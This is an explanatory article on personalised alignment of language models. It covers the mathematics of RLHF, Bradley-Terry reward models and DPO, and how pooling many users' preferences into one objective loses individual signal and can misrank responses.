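# Personalised alignment of language models, and what is lost when many users' preferences are pooled into one objective

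## How language models learn from preferences, and what personalising them means

Personalised alignment means adapting a language model's behaviour to an individual user's preferences. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Assistants built on these models get much of their manner from preference training, in which people choose between two responses to the same prompt and a developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers usually merge many people's choices into a pooled objective, a single training target that does not account for who made each choice. Every user then receives answers optimised for that target.

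Suppose two users, Ruth and Karl, ask an assistant how a heat pump works. Ruth wants two or three sentences, while Karl wants the whole cycle explained, including the refrigerant, the compressor and why the machine delivers more heat than the electricity it consumes. Both answers can be accurate and well written. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives a similar example, in which some people want a concise definition and others want a detailed explanation with examples. She argues that these people need different answers to the same question, not that they disagree about quality.

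### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect preference comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Then they optimise the language model to produce responses that score highly.

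InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022, is a well-documented early example of a language model trained on people's preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

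To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, as the RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* notes. It makes the chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

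Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, and developers set its parameters $\theta$ by minimising the average log-loss over the whole dataset $D$, where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

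$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is small when the model scores preferred responses well above rejected ones.

In the last step the developer trains the language model, written $\pi$, to earn high reward without straying far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

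$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could drift into text that the reward model scores very inaccurately, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

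Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that paper introduced, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best solution to the objective above ties each response's reward to the probability the language model assigns it, so Rafailov and colleagues put those probabilities into the log-loss in place of the reward.

Preference training is now only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly governs style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, so if any stage recorded a difference like Ruth and Karl's, it would be this one. Some of the comparisons now come from AI judges instead of people, but nobody outside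 the leading companies knows what proportion.

### Where the user drops out

Each entry in the dataset $D$ records a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, but not who made the choice. Ouyang and colleagues knew which contractor had made each judgment, and used that information to split the contractors into five groups for a side experiment. The reward model, however, takes only $x$ and $y$ as inputs, so the shared loss combines the comparisons without regard to who made them.

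If Ruth and Karl judge the same pair of heat-pump answers, and Ruth prefers the short one while Karl prefers the detailed one, the reward model cannot distinguish their disagreement from one person changing their mind. If 60% of a large crowd agrees with Ruth, the log-loss is lowest when the short answer scores $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, higher than the detailed one. The fitted model then predicts a 60% chance that any given user prefers the short answer, which is accurate for the crowd but not for Ruth or Karl.

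How often the trained model gives each answer depends on $\beta$. In Rafailov and colleagues' exact solution, each response's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If the two answers start out equally likely and no others are possible, $\beta = 1$ reproduces the 60–40 split. At $\beta = 0.1$ the short answer's share rises to about 98%, so Karl almost never sees the answer he wanted.

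Such conflicts are harder to see in real datasets than in this example. To save money, OpenAI had most of InstructGPT's comparisons judged only once each, so two contractors with opposite tastes would usually judge different prompts, and their disagreement would look like noise. Where contractors did judge the same items, they agreed about 73% of the time. Customers had written most of the prompts, so the contractors were also judging on behalf of other people. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) call the outcome a "tyranny of the crowdworker" and argue that such models were already personalised, by accident, to a handful of people. They point to two other early projects, one in which five contractors supplied half the data and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%.

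However, some evidence suggests that one score can carry over well to people whose choices played no part in fitting it. In the five-group experiment, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of contractors and tested them on the fifth, and accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. But all the contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same detailed instructions. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients often decide which values annotators should prioritise. Agreement among people paid to apply one standard is therefore weak evidence about users, who can judge by their own preferences.

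The formal fix adds only one variable to the reward. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the reward as $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ is the user, and seek the best behaviour for each user separately. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same change as asking which response is better for a specific user rather than which is better on average. The difficulty is getting the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out that every approach to conflicting preferences depends on being able to learn those preferences.

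### Individuals, groups and many views at once

Personalising to an individual succeeds when that person gets the answer they prefer. But one person rarely leaves enough feedback to learn from. Xie and colleagues note that designers therefore use feedback from users with similar tastes, as recommender systems do.

Adapting to a group is easier than adapting to one person, because a country or a profession supplies far more data. But a developer who finds that engineers like detail might give long answers to all engineers, including those who prefer short ones. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested how much a group label leaves out. They took 152 value profiles, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of basic human values, from a nationally representative survey and wrote 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict.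 Methods that picked out the values relevant to each question did better than prompting the model with the user's demographics or whole value profile, so knowing more about a person helped only when the method selected the relevant information.

Pluralistic alignment is a different aim: it asks how a model should handle disagreement across a population. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three versions:

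- An *Overton pluralistic* model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully reflects a given perspective, value or group.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose a user asks whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The first kind of model would set out the main positions. The second, if told to put people with limited mobility first, would base its answer on that priority. The third would favour expansion half the time if half the population did.

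A model can represent a population well and still serve its members badly. In the crowd where 60% want short answers, a model that always answers briefly satisfies 60% of requests. A model that matches the population, by answering briefly at random 60% of the time, satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A personalised model could in principle satisfy everybody, but that would not show whether it can represent a disagreement fairly to someone who wants to understand both sides. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, make this point in general terms and treat individual personalisation as related to pluralism but outside their main scheme. Xie and colleagues draw the boundary more loosely and call any single model "steerable" if its behaviour changes with the user. Whichever label is used, a good match to a population's answers does not show that any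 particular user is satisfied.

### What people differ about

Ruth and Karl differ over style. Differences in expertise look similar but matter more, because an explanation that suits a specialist may be useless to a beginner. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about gene editing. The bioethicist's answer includes efficacy figures and a warning about off-target effects, while the general reader's answer compares the technique to an eraser. Users also differ in their values. For a question about what happens after death, the same survey pairs a biological answer with one that draws on Christian scripture. One person's preferences can also change with the situation, and Karl may want Ruth's answer on a busy morning.

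Kirk and colleagues distinguish between personalising a model's communication style, personalising its values, and knowledge personalisation, in which the model retains information about its user. If a model had stored the fact that Ruth lives in a flat without a garden, a good answer to her about heat pumps would contain different information, whatever length of answer she prefers.

Differences over fact need to be treated separately from differences in taste, but the training data do not distinguish them. Suppose a third user believes, falsely, that heat pumps stop working below freezing, and prefers the response that agrees. The resulting comparison has the same form as Ruth's, recording the choice but not the reason for it. Lambert notes that the preferred response need not be correct, only better than the alternative. A personalised reward model fitted to this user's choices could learn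 the error as readily as a taste for brevity. Rafailov and colleagues say developers should want a model that can recognise a misconception held by half of people without asserting it half the time.

Sorensen and colleagues try to draw the line by defining two kinds of answer. A *correct* answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would accept. A *reasonable* answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". Read literally, the second definition counts popular misconceptions as reasonable, since significant swaths of the population agree with them. The definition allows for extra restrictions imposed from above, and factual questions have to depend mainly on those, because counting how many people agree can show where values differ but not how a heat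 pump behaves in January.

### A short history

Search engines, advertisers and recommender systems were tailoring results to users' clicks and purchases long before language models existed. Their designers had to work out what to offer a new user with no history (the cold start problem) and what to do when tastes change, and both problems also arise with language models. As Guan and colleagues point out, the main difference is that the older systems rank existing items, whereas a language model composes its answer.

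A second line of work came from data labelling. Researchers in natural language processing had usually merged several annotators' labels into one "gold" answer. Wu and Bodhwani describe an approach, now called perspectivist, in which researchers keep the individual judgments and reject the idea that every subjective item has a single gold answer. Ouyang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022. They wrote that no one could train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups.

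Kirk and colleagues applied the idea to individuals in March 2023. Searching by title in the main archive of computational linguistics, they found 124 papers on personalisation, but little connection between that work and the new methods of learning from human feedback. They predicted that there might one day be as many versions of ChatGPT as users. By 2025 there were several surveys of the subject. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by whether they change the text that goes into the model, a small set of added parameters, or the training objective. In 2026 Gârbacea argued that personal preferences should replace pooled ones as the normal target of training, within safety limits common to all users. Wu and Bodhwani, who reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects up to October 2026, were more concerned with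 how often the claims went beyond the evidence.

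## What a pooled objective throws away

A pooled objective can fail users in two ways. It can predict the average choice exactly and still be wrong about a user whose preferences differ from the average. It can also favour one response when another would benefit users more on average. A better method of fitting the shared score may reduce errors about the average benefit, but no shared score can reduce the loss to users who differ from the average.

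### Losing the individual's preference

Suppose a developer has unlimited data and trains two ideal predictors of people's choices. The pooled predictor takes a prompt and two responses as its inputs, and the per-user predictor also takes the user's identity. The developer scores both by log-loss, the quantity that reward-model training minimises. Write $C$ for the choice, $U$ for the user, and $S$ for the prompt together with its two responses. The pooled predictor's average loss is the entropy $H(C \mid S)$, the uncertainty about the choice that remains when only $S$ is known. The per-user predictor's loss is $H(C \mid S, U)$. Pooling loses the difference:

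$$H(C \mid S) - H(C \mid S, U) = I(C; U \mid S)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the user's identity and the choice, measured in bits per comparison when the logarithms are base 2. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all users choose with the same probabilities. It also equals the average KL divergence from each user's choice probability to the pooled one, so users with unusual tastes contribute most to it.

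If half the users pick response A over response B with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, the pooled rate is 0.5. A predictor that uses the pooled rate does no better than a coin toss and has an expected log loss of 1 bit per comparison. A predictor that uses each user's own rate has an expected log loss of only $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1$, or 0.47 bits. Pooling therefore adds 0.53 bits of loss per comparison.

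Now suppose everyone is indifferent and picks A half the time. The pooled rate is again 0.5, but the per-user predictor also loses 1 bit, so pooling does not increase the loss. If each person judges the pair only once, these two populations produce the same data.

The measure can be positive even when all users prefer the same answer. If half of them pick A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.6, the pooled rate is 0.75 and pooling loses about 0.09 bits. Yet the pooled and personalised predictors would both predict A every time and be right 75% of the time. Some of the lost information is about how firmly people hold a shared preference, and a developer who recovered it would still give everyone A.

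The definition describes ideal predictors. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) derives a similar identity for a panel of annotators whose ratings become known one at a time, and notes that it holds for the true probabilities but not necessarily for fitted models. A personalised reward model trained on ten comparisons per user could easily predict worse than a pooled one. The mutual information is the most that knowing the user could reduce prediction loss, and a given method may achieve less.

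A real shared reward model also falls short of the ideal pooled predictor. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest, in KL divergence, to the pooled rates. If $\bar p$ is the pooled rate and $p_r$ the rate that the fitted scores predict, the full gap between a shared reward model and the ideal per-user predictor has two parts:

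$$I(C; U \mid S) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, p_r)\big]$$

The second part can remain no matter how much data the developer collects. Under Bradley-Terry scores, the odds must multiply. If 60% of people prefer the first response to the second and 90% prefer the second to the third, about 93% should prefer the first to the third. A mixed population may not follow this rule, even if each member does. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likens ordinary training to assuming a single user whose preferences match the population average. Such a user may not exist, and the average may not even be consistent with the preferences of any one Bradley-Terry user.

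### What a second comparison adds

The developer can tell the divided population from the indifferent one by asking each user to judge the same pair twice. In the divided population, a user gives the same answer both times with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%. In the indifferent population, the probability is 50%. With 100 users, the developer should see around 82 repeated answers in the first case and around 50 in the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

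The developer has to know that both judgments came from the same person. Two people drawn at random from the divided population agree half the time, as two indifferent people would, so removing the user labels from the doubled dataset would again make the divided population indistinguishable from an indifferent one.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a method. Let $J_1$ be the chance that a user picks A both times, and $J_2$ the chance that the user picks A and then B. Their sum is the pooled rate for A, and $J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2$ is the variance of the choice probability across users. This variance is $0.41 - 0.25 = 0.16$ in the divided population and zero in the indifferent one. The paper then uses it to estimate the variance of the reward gap. The estimate is approximate, at about 2.6 for the divided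 population when the true figure is 4.8, but it does show that the users differ.

People who are asked the same question twice remember their first answer, and an indifferent person may repeat it just to be consistent. Shirali and colleagues' method can instead use one person's judgments on two different prompts. They train a model to predict the two choices jointly, then apply it to the case where the prompts are identical. This avoids repeating the question, but the result depends on how well the joint model generalises.

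An even split can also occur because people weren't paying attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that careless clicking can produce labels that are as random as possible while revealing nothing about reward. Repeated judgments don't distinguish inattention from indifference, since inattentive users contradict themselves as often as indifferent ones. They can establish that users differ consistently, but failing to find consistent differences doesn't prove that people have no preference.

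### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Besides the user's identity, this includes the day of the week, random errors of judgment, and the instructions an annotator was following. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the grant.

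The researchers write a response's utility as $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the response and $z$ is the hidden context. For a given $z$, the person always picks the response with higher utility and tosses a coin if the two are equal. The developer has only the pooled rate $p(a,b)$, the proportion of the time that $a$ beats $b$ when $z$ varies. Their first theorem (3.1) states that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average rate at which a response beats the alternatives:

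$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule, in which a candidate earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks lower.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the training loss, the slope with respect to each response's score $r(a)$ must be zero, which gives

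$$\lambda r(a) + \sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. Apart from that penalty, training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted total of wins matches its observed total. A response that wins more often therefore needs a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace versions of this identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and to Bradley and Terry themselves. The 2023 paper's contribution was to work out what it implies when the people making the comparisons want different things.

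Winning often is not the same as being liked most. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the point with three responses, whose utilities vary across the population as follows:

| Response | First 60% of users | Next 30% | Last 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The first response has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to either of the others. Pooled training still ranks the second response highest, because 90% of people prefer it to the third. The majority was right about every pair, so this result doesn't come from a majority outvoting a minority.

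Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that rewards broad acceptability over strong support. For people like Ruth and Karl, that can mean an answer of medium length. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of user. One strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. It wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative, so in this example the blandness would show only under very strong optimisation.

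The theorem also makes several idealising assumptions, including that data is unlimited and that each response can take any score, independently of the others. But real reward models compute all their scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result in which a restricted model of this kind ranks one response above another, even though every annotator preferred the second.

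The original theorem also assumes that developers sample pairs uniformly, so that every response is compared with every other equally often. If they don't, the same argument gives a weighted Borda count, in which comparisons against common responses count for more. The ranking can then depend on which responses the developer happened to generate. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, there are two equally common types of user. One type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has a higher average reward than the first, 5 against 4.5. Pooled training also ranks the second above the first when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but it reverses that order when the share rises to 4%, even though users' preferences are the same.

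To check how often this could matter, they estimated how much each group of respondents favoured each option in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the sampling altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option for 136. The survey options reflect real disagreements, though they are not chatbot responses.

### Misjudging the average

A population with a large mild majority and a small firm minority shows both losses at once. Suppose 80% of users favour response B by a reward gap of 1, and the other 20% favour A by a gap of 6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone in the majority picks B about 73% of the time, while someone in the minority picks it about 0.25% of the time. The pooled rate for B is

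$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.585$$

A shared reward model fitted to this rate scores B higher than A by $\log(0.585/0.415)$, or about 0.34. The users' own gaps average $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 6 = -0.4$, which favours A, so pooling gets the sign wrong. It also loses about 0.30 bits of information about individuals per comparison.

Optimising against the score magnifies the error, as it did with the heat-pump answers. If the two responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives B about 97% of the time. A model trained on the true average gap would have given A about 98% of the time.

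The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. A user can't choose A more than 100% of the time, so beyond a certain point a stronger preference barely changes the data. If the minority's gap were 60 instead of 6, the pooled rate for B would hardly move, though the average gap would now favour A by 11.2. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses the general case, where the majority has a gap of 1 and the minority has a gap of $M$ in the other direction, and finds that pooled fitting can pick the wrong response however large $M$ becomes. It also shows that, when rewards are linear in a response's features and the feature differences follow a normal distribution, pooled training amounts to a weighted average of users. Each user's weight is the variance of their choices, so people who waver count for more than people who are sure of what they want.

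Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, with a small example, that no method can always recover the average from the same anonymous data (Theorem 3.4). Response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so whichever response a method ranks higher, the ranking is wrong for one of them. More data of the same kind won't help.

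That proof assumes users who always pick the response they like better. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the noise in Bradley-Terry users' choices doesn't reveal how strongly they feel either. Even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data, any method's estimate of the average reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

Shirali and colleagues extend the result to every continuous model of choice. They prove that, without information about the annotators, no method can be guaranteed to learn the ranking by average reward, or even to beat guessing by a fixed margin. In one proof, they add indifferent users to a population and strengthen the preferences of the rest. If everyone favours A by 1, about 73% of choices go to A. If 1% of users favour A by 100 and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but only 50.5% of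 choices go to A. Repeating this step brings the split arbitrarily close to 50/50 without changing the average gap. The same is true of populations that favour B, so no fixed amount of data is enough to distinguish them from populations that favour A. In related work, researchers accept this limit and bound the worst-case loss, which they call distortion.

The impossibility results concern the worst case, and under some conditions pooling does rank responses correctly by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 covers the case where hidden context acts like the same kind of noise on every response. Each response's utility is then its average plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent, follow the same distribution, and have some chance of differing only slightly. Ordinary errors of judgment might fit that description, but a taste for brevity doesn't, because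 people who like the short answer more than average tend to like the long one less.

A symmetry condition covers some of the cases that this theorem misses. Aouad and colleagues show that if users' deviations from the average gap are symmetric, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. The population that splits 0.9 and 0.1 meets this condition. Its average gap is zero, so pooling correctly produces a tie, losing 0.53 bits about individuals but nothing about the average. The 80–20 population does not meet the condition, because the majority sits 1.4 above the average gap and the minority 5.6 below. Aouad and colleagues add that even under symmetry, standard pooled training can remain biased when one model has to score many different pairs.

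Simulations give some idea of how often training on pooled preferences misses the average preference. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public dataset of chatbot responses as if three types of user had judged it, one preferring long text, one short and one in between. A reward model trained on the anonymous labels still agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Aouad and colleagues used language-model personas calibrated to real people and found that standard training disagreed with the population's preferences 12% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide to ordinary use, because both studies relied on simulated users and Shirali and colleagues chose types with opposed tastes. They still suggest that a shared model usually gets the average right even when tastes differ. They don't measure how well that model serves each type of user, such as the one who wanted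 short answers.

Whether the average is the right target is also debatable, though the loss to the individual doesn't depend on the answer. A Bradley-Terry gap of 6 means that someone picks A about 99.8% of the time. That measures how consistent they are, and we need a further assumption to treat it as a measure of how much they care. Somebody might choose British spelling every time but hardly mind getting American. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and that Borda's tendency to discount them may be good or bad depending on the setting. Shirali and colleagues defend the average as the natural choice among rules whose ranking doesn't depend on arbitrary constants in users' scores, but they regard the choice of rule as a social and political question.

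### Looking for hidden context in data

If a reward model gives each response a single score, a response that everyone finds mediocre can look the same as one that half of people love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose distributional preference learning, in which the model outputs a spread of possible scores. In one version it predicts a mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(a)$ for each response. The gap between two responses' scores then has a mean $m$, which is the difference between their means, and a variance $v$, which is the sum of their variances. The training loss for a comparison where $a$ beat $b$ is

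$$-\log \Phi\big(m/\sqrt{v}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. From either version the researchers compute $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. They attribute the remainder to hidden context.

They tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Merging the two sets hides the criterion from the reward model. This caused little conflict at first, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. So the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed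 with their labels 63% of the time, similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators on the original dataset.

The mean-and-deviation version gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the merged data. The ten-level version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the merger without any label for the criterion. However, their values for the helpfulness data alone differ by 0.26, so a single $r^2$ is not a reliable estimate of how much people disagree, and comparing values between datasets is more informative.

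Merging the two criteria also affected how reward models handled jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The researchers collected jailbreaks and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 52.4% of the time when trained on helpfulness alone, 3.7% when trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1% when trained on both. With the ten-level model, they could rank responses by a score near the bottom of each predicted range, which penalises responses that the two criteria score differently. That cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

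The experiment is good evidence that hidden context has a measurable effect, but the researchers deliberately mixed two sharply opposed instructions, and differences between people may be subtler. The impossibility result also applies to this method, because it learns from the same anonymous comparisons. If A and B split people evenly, the formula above requires only that their means be equal, and any standard deviations fit equally well. The model has to infer the spread from how A and B fare against other responses and from the assumption that scores follow a normal curve. Even a perfect estimate of the spread would show only that users disagree about a response, not which of them is Ruth.

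### How much annotator information is enough

Developers can get around the impossibility result by recording who made each comparison and asking each person more than once. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats developers need to rank language models by average utility when users may differ in any way. One comparison per person and task reveals only the average of users' choice rates. A second reveals their variance, which is enough to tell a divided population from an indifferent one, and $d$ comparisons reveal the first $d$ moments. The average reward gap depends on the whole distribution, so for any fixed $d$ there are two populations that match on everything the developer can measure but have opposite average preferences.

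The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect, so halving $\Delta$ adds a fixed number of repeats. But with the obvious method, which estimates each user's gap, caps it at the largest possible value and averages the results, halving $\Delta$ can quadruple the repeats needed. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on logarithmic growth in the worst case. One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random, and in simulations it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 per person and task, although a few cases needed many more. The requirement can also be lower if users' tastes share a known structure. Halpern and colleagues cite work on rewards that are linear in a response's features, where two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole mix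 of user types.

The theorem requires repeated votes by the same person on the same task, and existing datasets seldom come close to this. Aiyer and Shao give the example of LM Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Its January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

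## Measuring how much personal signal a dataset holds

A developer can estimate whether personalisation is worth attempting before training a personalised model. They keep user identifiers, measure how often users agree with each other and with themselves, and compute how well the majority's choice predicts each user's. From these figures they can estimate the room for personalisation, which is the gap between the best a shared model can do and the limit set by users' own consistency. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed most of this scheme in *When Personalization Meets Reality* and tried it on three datasets.

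### Agreement between users

Developers need to keep annotator identifiers from the start, because they usually can't reconstruct them later. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* counts 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators in Anthropic's public preference data, but the data don't show who made each one. Each person also has to judge enough items. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), which analyses people's ratings of things such as pictures, excluded two datasets that had no rater identifiers and another in which each person had rated only 13 images.

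With user identifiers in place, the developer takes pairs of responses that several users have judged and counts how often two randomly chosen users pick the same response. Dong and colleagues instead report the share of response pairs on which any user dissents. Unlike the agreement rate between two random users, that share rises with the number of users. If everyone departs from the common choice 10% of the time by accident, a group of five will disagree on 41% of pairs, and a group of 50 on more than 99%.

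It also gives a quick check on how well any shared model could do. Let $q$ be the pooled rate for one of the two responses, which *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines as the average of the annotators' own choice probabilities. Two random users then agree on the pair with probability

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The best shared predictor always names the more popular response, so it is right with probability $m = \max(q, 1-q)$. Substituting $m$ into the first equation and solving gives

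$$m = \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{a - 1/2}{2}}$$

A dataset contains many pairs, and the developer may know only the average agreement, $A$. The square-root curve bends downwards, so the average of $m$ can't be higher than the curve's value at $A$. It can't be lower than $A$ either, because $m$ is at least as large as $a$ on every pair. Therefore

$$A \;\le\; \text{best shared accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A - 1/2}{2}}$$

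If two randomly chosen users agree on 68% of response pairs on average, the best possible shared predictor is right between 68% and 80% of the time. It is right 80% of the time if every pair divides users 80 to 20, and 68% of the time if users are unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

The check applies to any choice between two options, including designers' choices between interfaces. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which puts the highest accuracy a shared model could reach between 73% and 84%. The reward models in the five-group experiment were about 70% accurate on contractors they hadn't learned from. If the agreement and accuracy figures describe similar pairs, disagreement doesn't explain all the errors, and a better shared model could have avoided some of them.

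### Why disagreement alone proves little

The agreement rate doesn't show whether a personalised model could do better. In each of the four imaginary datasets below, users agree with each other on 68% of pairs:

| Users' preferences | Agreement with oneself | Best shared predictor | Best personalised predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same favourite and picks it 80% of the time | 68% | 80% | 80% |
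| On each pair, 80% of users always pick one response and 20% the other | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Everyone agrees on 36% of pairs and is indifferent on the rest | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Everyone agrees on 36% of pairs, and users split evenly but firmly on the rest | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Personalisation could add 20 or 32 percentage points where users have firm preferences, but nothing where their answers are just inconsistent. Gârbacea objects that standard training treats disagreement between users as noise when it is a meaningful signal. Whether she is right about a particular dataset depends on how often each user gives the same answer when asked again, which developers seldom measure.

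The repeated judgments described in the previous section fill in that column. Let $R$ be the rate at which users repeat their choice. If a user's two answers are independent apart from that user's own preference, then

$$R - A = 2 \times \text{the average variance of users' choice probabilities}$$

The variance is taken across users, separately for each pair. For the earlier population that split 0.9 and 0.1, half the gap between 82% and 50% is 0.16, the same variance as before. If $R$ equals $A$, users are as likely to contradict themselves as each other, and the data contain no differences between users for a personalised model to learn. The developer should measure both rates on the same pairs, since easy pairs raise both.

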